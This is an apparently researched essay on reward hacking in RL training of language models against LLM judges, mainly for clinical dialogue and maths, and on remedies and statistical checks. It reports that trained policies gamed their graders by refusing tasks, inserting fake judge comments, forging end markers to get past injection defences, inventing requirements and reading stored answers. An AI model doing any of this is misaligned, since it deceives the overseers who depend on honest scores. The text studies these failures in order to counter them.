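Quality seems to have risen where the policy could improve by using what it already knew. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the base model scored 0.75 out of 1 with the medical rubric in its prompt, far above what it scored after training without the rubric in its prompt. The model knew much of what the rubric required but usually left it out, and even an inaccurate reward could teach it to include more. The arithmetic policies had less to gain, since even a perfect reward raised their accuracy by only a few points, so exploiting the autorater's errors was the easiest way to raise their scores.

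Whether quality stalled or fell seems to depend on how much the exploit interfered with the task. A model can learn to present a wrong sum convincingly without getting more sums wrong. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, refusing the task earned the highest scores, so the score could rise only as the answers became useless.

In Wang's experiment, a stronger autorater prevented the loss of accuracy for as long as training lasted. It seems to have done more than delay the loss, because the share of wrong answers that the 7-billion-parameter autorater accepted levelled off well below 100%. In the medical experiment, a stronger autorater prevented the decline on HealthBench within 475 steps, but only reduced the decline in overall quality as judged without a rubric.

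Liu and colleagues' results suggest it is risky to conclude from runs of this length that reward hacking has been prevented. Their reasoning autoraters would also have appeared to work at step 475, because the rapid rise in gold scores came hundreds of steps later. None of these studies trained a policy against an autorater as capable as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they can't show how much longer ResidencyRL could have continued before physicians preferred an earlier version of the model.

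## How can a real gain be told from one that exists only for the autorater?

A training score can rise while the outputs get better, stay the same or get worse, so a developer needs a second measure to tell which happened. Most tests keep part of the training setup and replace the rest, and they can reveal errors only in the part they replace.

### What each test can miss

The easiest test is to keep the autorater and change the rubric. If the model has only learned to mention what the training rubric lists, its advantage should shrink under new criteria. But if the autorater overrates a style, such as long, orderly writing, the advantage will survive the change. It can also survive if both rubrics share a weakness, such as giving most of their weight to what an answer includes.

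A held-out autorater can reveal errors peculiar to the one that supplied the reward. If both come from the same model family, they probably share many preferences. An autorater from another developer should share fewer, and in the psychiatric study it measured a noticeably smaller gain. Its scores will still reflect any mistakes in the rubric and reference answers, and any errors common to language models.

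Tasks with checkable answers take little judgment to grade. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that such questions lack the complexity of real use and may have leaked into a model's training data. Leakage is less of a problem when comparing a base model with its trained version, because both have seen whatever leaked before reinforcement learning began. Limited coverage is a bigger problem, because a developer who checks only the diagnosis won't find out whether the model frightened the patient or ordered unnecessary scans.

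Blinded experts supply the human judgment that the autorater stands in for, but they can make the same errors as the autorater. A physician who reads a transcript may admire a thorough interview without experiencing how long it takes, and confident, well-organised writing impresses people as well as autoraters. Expert samples are also small. If a model makes a dangerous error in 1% of consultations, a sample of 97 has a 38% chance of containing none.

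Patient outcomes are the closest measure of what a clinical model is meant to achieve, but they are slow to appear and depend on much besides the consultation. Serious harm is also rare. If it followed 2% of consultations with the base model and 1.5% with the trained model, a randomised trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could easily miss a real improvement or decline. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues treat monitoring health outcomes as a long-term ideal, and note that separate organisations often hold the relevant data. Neither of the Google studies measured outcomes in real patients.

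### Why agreement among autoraters is weak evidence

Checking whether several autoraters agree helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one of the leaderboards, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the questions had four options and the models picked among the three wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time.

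*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that models with the same architecture or developer had more similar errors. But it also reports highly correlated errors among the larger and more accurate models, even when their architectures and developers differ, so choosing an autorater from another developer may not help much at the frontier. The technology news site The Decoder describes a separate study of more than 130 models that also found errors became more alike as models became more capable.

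These figures come mostly from models answering questions with fixed answers. According to the second study, its measure still needs to be extended to free text. The correlation between two autoraters that grade medical conversations could be higher or lower.

A second autorater adds much less evidence if it tends to make the same errors as the first. Suppose an autorater picks the better of two models in 80% of comparisons, whichever model that is. It is then four times as likely to pick the trained model if that model is better than if it is worse (0.80/0.20). If a second, equally accurate autorater makes independent errors, the two are 16 times as likely to both pick the trained model if it is better (0.64/0.04). But if the second is also wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is wrong, the ratio is only six (0.72/0.12).

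Adding more autoraters doesn't solve this. If every pair has errors with a correlation of ρ, the average of k autoraters has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

where σ² is the error variance of one autorater. With a ρ of 0.5, five autoraters are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. This formula covers only errors that vary from case to case, not a bias that all the autoraters share.

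Training makes agreement even less informative, because it produces more of the outputs that the first autorater wrongly favours. In the extreme case where every favourable verdict from the first autorater is an error, the second autorater in the example would still agree with 60% of them.

### ResidencyRL's argument from transfer

Liévin and colleagues maintain that the pattern of their results is "evidence against pure reward hacking". Their argument has roughly this form:

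1. The trained model did better than its base model in five evaluations whose cases, interaction formats and rubrics differed from those in training.
2. A model that had only learned to exploit the training reward would not have improved so consistently elsewhere.
3. Blinded physicians also preferred the trained model, and did not find it worse in safety or communication.
4. The gains are therefore not pure reward hacking.

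The conclusion is limited because, with the word "pure", it rules out only the possibility that the whole gain is inflation. Premise 1 holds with small exceptions, such as a half-percentage-point drop on one CRAFT-MD measure.

Premise 2 is the weak one because Gemini supplied the reward and also graded the multi-visit benchmark, the oncology cases and the clinician-designed telehealth cases. The three results therefore aren't independent confirmations that care improved.

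Gains were small on the two remaining benchmarks, AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD, which compare the model's diagnosis with a known answer. The large gains appear where scores depend most on Gemini's judgment, which suggests they may exist only for the autorater. But the tests also differ in subject, and diagnosis on ordinary telehealth cases had improved little even when Gemini graded it.

The accuracy results are also somewhat stronger evidence together than separately. The two AgentClinic comparisons had p-values of 0.176 and 0.079, which correspond to z-scores of 1.35 and 1.76 in the same direction. Stouffer's method, which adds the z-scores and divides by the square root of their number, gives 2.20, or a p-value of about 0.03. This combined result should be discounted a little because nobody planned the combination in advance and it leaves out CRAFT-MD. Still, a real gain of around five percentage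 points explains the result better than no gain does.

Another result doesn't depend on any grader's judgment. On the AgentClinic cases drawn from hospital records, the trained model's consultations averaged 15.8 turns, against 11.2 for the base model. The trained model also asked more questions with a patient simulator it had never encountered in training.

Liévin and colleagues add that several other groups now use similar training for clinical dialogue, which they think reinforces the generality of their finding. This seems to me the least persuasive part of the case, because other groups' choice of method doesn't show how much of this model's gain is real. Some of those groups also trained on rubrics generated by a language model.

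### What the physicians' preference establishes

Premise 3 alone could support the conclusion. If training had only raised the scores Gemini gives, physicians should have divided about evenly between the models. Instead, they preferred the trained model in 87.6% of cases (95% confidence interval roughly 80% to 93%), so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Medically trained readers, who didn't know which model was which, usually judged the trained model's consultations better than the base model's. Both models ran inside a different system from the one used in training, so the improvement wasn't confined to the training instructions and tools.

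It doesn't show that patients would be better off. The physicians judged 99 of 100 consultations realistic for each model, but a transcript can look realistic even if real patients would have become impatient, misunderstood a question or left something out. In the psychiatric study, the measured gain was smaller when people played the patients. A separate blinded review of 100 oncology cases also used simulated patients. The oncologists described more targeted histories and earlier attention to warning signs, but Liévin and colleagues don't report how often the oncologists preferred each model.

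The result also may not hold for a longer training run, because policies in other experiments developed their most damaging strategies only after hundreds of steps.

Finally, a preference rate doesn't show what share of the autorater's gain was real. To estimate that share, experts and the autorater have to measure the same thing on the same scale.

### Correcting the score with a small expert sample

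Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap scores with a few trusted ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse its use with language-model judges. Applied to a gain from training, it works as follows. The autorater scores both models on a large number of cases, N. Experts rate both models on a smaller random sample of n other cases, which the autorater scores as well. Then

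corrected gain = mean autorater delta over the N cases + mean of (expert delta − autorater delta) over the n cases

Suppose the autorater measures an average gain of 0.60 points, but in the expert sample its deltas average 0.25 points higher than the experts'. Subtracting this difference gives a corrected gain of 0.35 points. On average, this correction removes all of the autorater's bias relative to the experts, even if the developer doesn't know what caused it.

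The standard error, which measures the uncertainty from sampling, is

√(σ_A²/N + σ_D²/n)

where σ_A is the standard deviation of the autorater's deltas and σ_D is that of the differences between experts and autorater. With 1,000 autorater deltas that have a standard deviation of 0.6, and 100 expert-checked cases whose differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, this gives

√(0.36/1,000 + 0.64/100) = 0.082

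If the experts' own deltas have a standard deviation of 0.9, the 100 expert ratings alone would give a standard error of 0.9/√100 = 0.090. Getting to 0.082 without the autorater would take about 120 expert ratings, so adding the 1,000 automated scores saves only about 20. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 differences, and more automated scores can't reduce that part.

The method can even make the standard error larger than it would be with the experts alone. If the differences had a standard deviation of 1.0, it would be 0.102. Dorner and colleagues describe a version that avoids this by giving the autorater less weight when it tracks the experts poorly. In the first example, the best weight is about two-thirds, and the standard error falls to 0.080.

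The experts have to review a random sample of cases. If they review only consultations that look suspicious, the correction will probably be too large. They also have to use the same scale as the autorater. The physicians in the ResidencyRL study did not, so the formula can't be applied directly to that study.

### Why the correction expires

Training changes the outputs, and the autorater's average error can change with them. Suppose the developer trains the same model for longer and the autorater's mean delta rises from 0.60 to 0.80. Using the old correction of −0.25 gives a gain of 0.55, which looks like further progress. But the old correction has a hidden consequence:

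new autorater mean + (old expert mean − old autorater mean) = old expert mean + rise in the autorater's mean

The formula counts every further rise in the autorater's score as real. If experts would still rate the gain at 0.35, the right correction is now −0.45. The developer can discover this only by having experts rate the new version's outputs, though the same cases can be reused.

Even then, a sample of 100 may be too small to show whether the improvement is real. If two independently corrected gains each have a standard error of 0.082, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.116, so an apparent improvement of 0.20 could be due to chance. Rating both versions on the same cases would usually make the comparison more precise.

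Instead of relying on experts, a developer could try to estimate the autorater's biases from its own verdicts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines a model that estimates the quality of each answer together with the autorater's preference for features such as elaborateness. If elaborate answers win more often, they may be better or the autorater may just favor them, and the verdicts look the same either way. How much of the advantage counts as bias therefore depends on an assumption built into the model. A few trusted labels can test that assumption, but only for a particular autorater, feature and task. Another remedy is to present the same content in different forms, such as a plain and an elaborate version of one answer, so that a difference in the verdicts can't come from the content.

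### How much expert work a correction can save

The saving depends on the correlation r between the autorater's scores and the experts'. With the best weighting and an unlimited supply of automated scores, each expert rating is worth

1 / (1 − r²)

ratings. The example above implies an r of 0.49, so 100 expert ratings could never be worth more than about 132. In the psychiatric study, the correlation of deltas was 0.40 when the autorater and the psychiatrists graded the same transcripts, and 0.09 when the autorater graded simulated conversations instead. Those are rank correlations, so the formula is only approximate here, but it puts the greatest possible saving at about 16% of the expert ratings in the first case and less than 1% in the second.

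Dorner and colleagues prove a more general limit for scores that are either right or wrong. If the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. The judge, also 90% accurate, rejects all the model's wrong answers but also rejects correct answers to another 10% of the questions, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so 100 trusted labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate at most as precise as 180 trusted labels would alone.

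In experiments with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the savings were smaller than the theoretical maximum. They exceeded a factor of two only when the best available models judged much weaker ones.

The strict form of this limit may not apply to a clinical autorater whose prompt contains the correct diagnosis, because it can then be better at grading an answer than at finding one. The proof also covers only yes-or-no scores, although Dorner and colleagues obtain a somewhat weaker result when the judge gives scores on a continuous scale.

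A high rate of agreement can't replace the expert sample, because a judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time may still overstate one model's score by 10 percentage points and understate another's by 10. Without more information about its errors, the judge can reliably rank only models that differ by more than 20 points.

In the worst case, the judge ranks models in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades models against its own answers. Two better models also get those 80 right, and of the remaining 20, the first gets 5 right and the second gets 15. The judge gives the first model 95, because they share 15 wrong answers, and the second 85, because they share only 5. The true scores are 85 and 95, so a model that improved beyond its judge in this way would seem to get worse.

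### Choosing among answers to the same prompt

A corrected average can show whether a model has improved, but it doesn't make the autorater better at ranking answers to the same prompt, which best-of-n and GRPO require. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much an ordinary validity check can overstate this ability.

GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Over all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. Landesberg then calculated how much the judge's choice improved on a random one:

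recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

Recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The overall correlation was higher because some prompts got better answers than others from every model. These differences accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, but agreeing about them doesn't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores on a scale from 0 to 100, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied.

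The choice of answers can also make a judge look better. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four answers. An autorater that can easily tell a weak base model's answers from those of its trained version may still rank several answers from the trained version poorly.

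Direct comparison recovered much of the lost information when there were only two answers. It cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, though 500 of the 7,000 pairs were easy. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. Recalibrating the scores of five judges raised their overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged.

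The experiment closest to GRPO drew several answers from a single model. The overall correlation was 0.70, which many developers would find reassuring, but recovery was only 2.2%. That exact figure means little because the pilot had just 24 prompts and another language model provided the reference scores.

Landesberg did not train a model on any of these scores, so the results apply to best-of-n more than to GRPO. For best-of-n, a developer can test the gain directly by having blinded experts compare the autorater's choice with a randomly chosen answer to the same prompt.

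## What keeps an autorater valid for longer?

A remedy can work on a fixed set of outputs and still fail in training, because the policy adapts to the autorater. For example, pairwise comparison helped a judge choose between two existing answers in Landesberg's study, but it sped up reward hacking when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it as a training reward in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The table therefore lists the kind of test used for each remedy.

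| Remedy | Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Continued training | Reward hacking still occurred |
| Early stopping on expert-checked cases | Indirect, from training curves | Quality often peaked before the score did |
| Pairwise comparison | Continued training | Policies exploited it |
| Debate | Continued training, mathematics only | The judge stayed accurate for longer |
| Explicit penalties | Continued training | A large effect on one model, none on another |
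| Rubric revision | Continued training | Better models, but no proof of lasting protection |
| Deterministic checks | Mainly prompt optimisation | Blocked several known failures |
| Several autoraters | Fixed outputs | Less overstatement and slightly better choices |
| Updating the autorater | Little controlled evidence | Unclear |

### Limiting the optimisation

Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence from the base model. In the version given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training maximises

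average reward − β × KL

where β sets the penalty's strength. Developers often estimate the penalty token by token. If the policy chooses a token with probability 0.5 and the base model would have chosen it with probability 0.1, that token costs β × log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61β.

The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. Suppose a habit appears in 10% of the base model's outputs and adds 0.2 points to the score. The ideal policy under this objective has the habit in 45% of its outputs if β is 0.1, and in 14% if β is 0.5. These figures are the same whether the habit is a useful safety question or an empty phrase that the autorater overrates.

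A rare but very effective exploit is even harder to suppress. If it appears in one output in a million and adds 5 points, β has to exceed 0.36 to keep it out of most of the ideal policy's outputs. At that value, the useful habit would spread only from 10% of outputs to 16%. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so these values of β don't carry over to it directly, but suppressing the exploit still conflicts with letting the useful habit spread. This conflict may explain why the penalty didn't prevent reward hacking for Liu and colleagues, who left it out of their main runs because it brought no improvement.

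Stopping early also limits the optimisation, but the developer has to know when to stop. Scores on new cases are a poor guide if they come from the same autorater. Kenton and colleagues trained a policy on competition-style mathematics problems and compared its reward on training problems with its reward on new ones. The gap was much smaller when the reward came from a language-model judge than when it came from the known answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each. A policy that has learned to exploit these weaknesses can therefore do so on new cases too, and the developer can't detect this from the held-out score.

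Experts can give that warning. The developer saves a copy of the model at intervals, has experts compare it blind with the last accepted copy on the same cases, and stops training when they no longer prefer the newer one. This is expensive. If experts would prefer the newer copy 60% of the time, a check needs about 194 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is twice the 97 telehealth cases in which physicians compared ResidencyRL's two models. If the developer runs many checks and keeps the copy with the best result, part of that result will be luck, so the final estimate should come from new cases.

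When optimising prompts, Wahi uses an automatic check that raises a warning if the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on a frozen set of held-out cases. The check is only as reliable as the labels on the held-out cases, and some of those labels depend on a language model's verdict.

### Comparing outputs with each other

If most outputs get the top score, an autorater can compare them instead of grading each one. In Liu and colleagues' version, an output's reward is the share of the other outputs in its GRPO group that it beats. A group of eight has 28 pairs to compare, and training took roughly six times as long as it did when outputs were scored separately. A knockout tournament needs only seven comparisons for eight outputs, but it gives little information about how the losing outputs rank.

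Developers of large models already use such methods. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the judge for the language model Kimi K3 writes a rubric and then ranks candidate outputs in a tournament. The paper notes that the developers don't report whether the judge's scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that the judge is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

Pairwise comparison can separate outputs that tie on an absolute scale, but if the outputs are equally good, the differences reflect only the judge's preferences. Pairwise comparison also fixes the average reward in a group at one half, so that average can't show whether the policy is improving. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked progress by comparing the policy with a fixed model, GPT-4o.

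In a preliminary experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the policy exploited the judge faster when the judge saw a correct solution next to a wrong one than when it saw one solution at a time, even with the total number of judgments matched. They had hoped the comparison would make the judge harder to fool, but the judge was choosing solutions for reasons other than correctness.

One of Liu and colleagues' policies learned a trick specific to pairwise comparison. It added invented requirements to the user's request and then met them in its own answer. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real, which biased it against the competing answer. Pairwise comparison can reveal differences that a saturated scale hides, but neither experiment suggests that it makes a judge harder to fool.

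### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues got better results with debate. One model learns two roles: a solver, which answers a problem, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The judge never changes, but the critic can point out errors the judge would otherwise miss.

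The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The policy's peak accuracy on those problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between having no critic and using the known answers.

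Without a critic, the reward kept rising after accuracy peaked and began to fall, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with correctness. The solver had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer.

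The reported 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak accuracy overstates the certainty. The calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is, and it pools only four debate runs and three ordinary ones.

Debate also takes longer to train. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. They also had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, its objections grew longer and it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward long text. The limit prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

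Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. It was told to confirm correct solutions, but it got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solver's answer, and late in training it rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. With the weaker judge, letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply.

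Not all the evidence favours debate. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. They attribute the difference from their own results partly to the Wells study's easier problems and artificially restricted policy.

In a medical consultation, a critic could point the autorater to a warning sign in the transcript. But it could also criticize the doctor for not asking one more question, much as the mathematics critic learned to object to minor details in the wording of problems. Kenton and colleagues caution that a judge may be much worse at telling persuasion from sound reasoning when there is no objective answer.

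### Improving the rubric

ResidencyRL grades eight groups of criteria separately, each with the true case as a reference. This takes eight calls per consultation, although they can run at the same time. Liévin and colleagues cite research on medical AI evaluation in which separate criteria improved agreement with experts. That evidence is about measuring outputs and doesn't show that separate grading slows reward hacking.

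*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests explicit penalties more directly, comparing training with and without a penalty for invalid outputs while keeping everything else the same. The task was to write process models, which are formal descriptions of workflows. The penalty made no significant difference for Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely produced invalid outputs to begin with.

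With the penalty, Qwen 2.5 14B scored higher on syntactic quality (0.888 vs. 0.750 without it) and slightly higher on semantic quality (0.567 vs. 0.547), but lower on pragmatic quality (0.923 vs. 0.964). Without the penalty, the model had converged on a template. A penalty can therefore prevent a shortcut, but only if the model would otherwise take it, and it may lower the score on another dimension.

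Developers can also revise the criteria. Zhang and colleagues' refined rubrics produced better models than their first version, but a rubric that helps an autorater agree with a more trusted autorater doesn't necessarily protect it from exploitation. In Liu and colleagues' study, adding rubrics written by the gold model raised an untrained Qwen3-14B judge's agreement with that model from 41.7 to 60.9. Policies still exploited the version of the judge they trained against, even though its agreement was higher still.

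Repeatedly revising a judge's rubric may also stop helping. Wahi did this for six rounds to bring the judge's ratings of software closer to the reference ratings, and the improvement levelled off. The only reliable gain came from fixing the order in which the judge produced the parts of its output.

Revising a rubric during training also means that the training curve no longer measures progress, because a score of 4 at step 500 may not mean the same as a 4 at step 100. The developer can regrade saved outputs with the new rubric to make the scores comparable, but this doesn't show whether the new criteria are closer to what experts value.

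### Using deterministic checks

When a program scores an answer by comparing it with a known value, the answer's style doesn't affect the score. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a reward that combines such a check with a model's judgment. In the example, a calculus problem has the correct answer 117. A response with that answer gets 1.0, and one with 118, a known near miss, gets 0.6. For any other answer, the base reward is a model's score for the reasoning. The reward falls by 0.3 if the response repeats steps without reaching the correct answer and by 0.5 if it doesn't mark its final answer properly, to a minimum of 0.

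This design protects the ranking only if the reasoning score is capped below 1. Otherwise, a persuasive wrong answer can receive as much reward as the correct one. The model also classifies responses as repetitive or not, so that part of the reward isn't deterministic.

In Wahi's prompt-optimisation system, mechanical checks can overrule the language model that reviews each proposed change. The system applies a change only if it passes both the checks and the review, and keeps it only if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall. Wahi adopted this arrangement after finding, among other failures, that agents with a true pass rate of 68% had scored 100% on their tests by reading stored answers.

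The tests also include canary cases that no honest system can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. These measures come from a field report on rewriting prompts and haven't had a controlled test in reinforcement learning. After a rejection, the optimiser can see the reviewer's objections and revise its proposal up to three times. Wahi acknowledges that it may therefore learn to satisfy the reviewer instead of improving the prompt.

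Deterministic checks can also be wrong. In Wahi's compliance tests, an extracted passage passes only if the words it shares with the reference passage make up at least half of all the words that appear in either passage. If a correct 25-word extract leaves out 35 words of boilerplate from a 60-word reference, the overlap is 25/60, or 42%, and the extract fails. Deterministic code that filled in a 3 for every missing software rating also caused the failure in which the optimiser deleted the rubric.

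ResidencyRL uses deterministic rules to penalise formatting failures, missing endings and long conversations. A program could also check prescriptions against the allergies listed in the case or flag doses outside a permitted range. But it still takes judgment to assess whether the doctor responded well to a frightened patient, and rewarding only what a program can check would encourage the policy to neglect the rest.

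### Combining autoraters

Averaging several autoraters reduces the errors they don't share. If four autoraters have equal error variance and independent errors, their average has 25% of the error variance of a single autorater. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, the average still has 70%. Shared error accounts for 60 of those percentage points, and averaging cannot reduce it. Individual errors account for the other 10, down from 40 in a single autorater.

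*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that disagreement among autoraters is a misleading sign of danger. Disagreement here is the average squared distance from the panel's mean score, with each autorater's error variance set to 1. If the autoraters are equally generous overall, the four with independent errors have an expected disagreement of 0.75, while the four with correlated errors have 0.30. Yet the correlated panel's average score has 2.8 times the error variance, even though its members agree more.

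This also limits what a panel can do under selection. For errors with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, Afrin and Shihab prove that the selected output's expected overstatement can't exceed

√(2v log K)

plus any constant error for that prompt. Here v is the variance of the panel's average error (more precisely, a bound on how widely it spreads), and K is the number of candidates. With 32 candidates, the limit is 2.63 for one autorater, 2.20 for four with a correlation of 0.6, and 1.32 for four independent ones.

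In a test with real models, a panel of four had about the same error variance as 1.5 independent models would. This may understate the benefit of using a panel, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's random errors look exactly like an error shared by the whole panel.

They also tested panels on arithmetic problems with known answers. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and the panels chose among them. Averaging five judges' scores picked a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the judges' average individual result (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). A perfect judge would have reached only 36.7%, because the other problems had no correct solution to choose. Averaging also significantly reduced overstatement. Five other ways of choosing, including taking the lowest score or giving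 less weight to judges with similar errors, got between 7.5% and 10.8% right, and none was distinguishable from the plain average.

Five judges cost about five times as much as one if their calls cost the same. The small improvement was also measured on fixed outputs, not during training. Afrin and Shihab ran a pilot in which they trained a model, but three runs were too few to show a benefit or rule one out. They cite earlier research on reward models in which ensembles often reduced overoptimisation, especially when their members differed before fine-tuning. In that research, failures shared by all members remained exploitable.

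### Updating the autorater

As the policy trains, its outputs will become less like those used to check a fixed autorater. A developer can collect the current policy's outputs, have experts label them, and retrain the autorater or add the labeled examples to its prompt. This can correct errors the policy already exploits, but each update requires more expert work, and the policy can learn to exploit new errors before the next one.

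Corrections to an autorater can fail. After preliminary runs, Liu and colleagues added markers separating the output from the judge's instructions, and a rule against manipulative text. The policy that learned to refuse tasks got around these defenses by writing a false end marker before the text praising its refusal.

An approach that needs fewer resources is to let the autorater change along with the policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports that DeepSeek-V4 serves as its own reward model, guided by rubrics, and that Kimi K2's training used pairwise critiques of its own outputs. As the policy improves, its ability to judge may improve too.

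Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, both often learn to accept the same mistakes. A score reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a convincing fabrication can receive the same grade. If the labels for the evaluator's next version come from a model that can't tell them apart either, retraining will preserve the mistake.

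Two experiments offer some support for this concern. Zhou's model, trained on its own verdicts, approved far more of its answers without becoming more accurate. When Chen and colleagues' model learned to write its own rubrics, its scores on outside benchmarks hardly improved in the second half of the run. Neither result shows that a co-evolving autorater must fail. A direct test would train policies against a frozen autorater, one updated with expert labels and one updated with its own labels, and have experts judge the policies throughout training.

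### How much outside checking is needed?

Some researchers are optimistic that soft rewards, which depend on judgment instead of a known answer, can scale if developers verify them well enough. Liévin and colleagues write that two earlier medical models, Baichuan-M2 and Baichuan-M3, established rubric-verified simulation as an effective training signal. Blinded physicians then preferred Liévin and colleagues' own model in most cases. Kenton and colleagues consider their results encouraging for using debate to help weaker models supervise stronger ones, since the judge in their experiment remained useful after the policy had overtaken it.

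In both studies, though, the evidence that the reward had worked came from outside the reward itself, from physicians for ResidencyRL and from known answers for the mathematics problems. These results support training on automated scores, but they don't show that a developer can do without outside checks.

Others argue that no amount of automated judging can replace such checks. Wahi wants language-model judges demoted "from oracle to advisor". Afrin and Shihab give a mathematical reason. If every autorater on a panel overrates the same feature, they give the same scores as they would if the feature really improved quality. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs an external measure or a further assumption.

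Another language model may not be a good enough external check on an autorater. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on arithmetic problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A developer checking an autorater on open-ended tasks could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which judge they used.

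In both Google studies, the researchers also treat outside clinical evidence as necessary. Schmidgall and colleagues describe simulation as a testbed, and they had psychiatrists play the patients and grade the interviews. Liévin and colleagues say their model still needs prospective validation in real clinical work to establish its usefulness.

A formal guarantee would need far more data than either study collected from clinicians. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on how much a selected answer's score can overstate its quality, using two external measures whose errors are uncorrelated. With 80 pairs of answers to arithmetic problems, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000.
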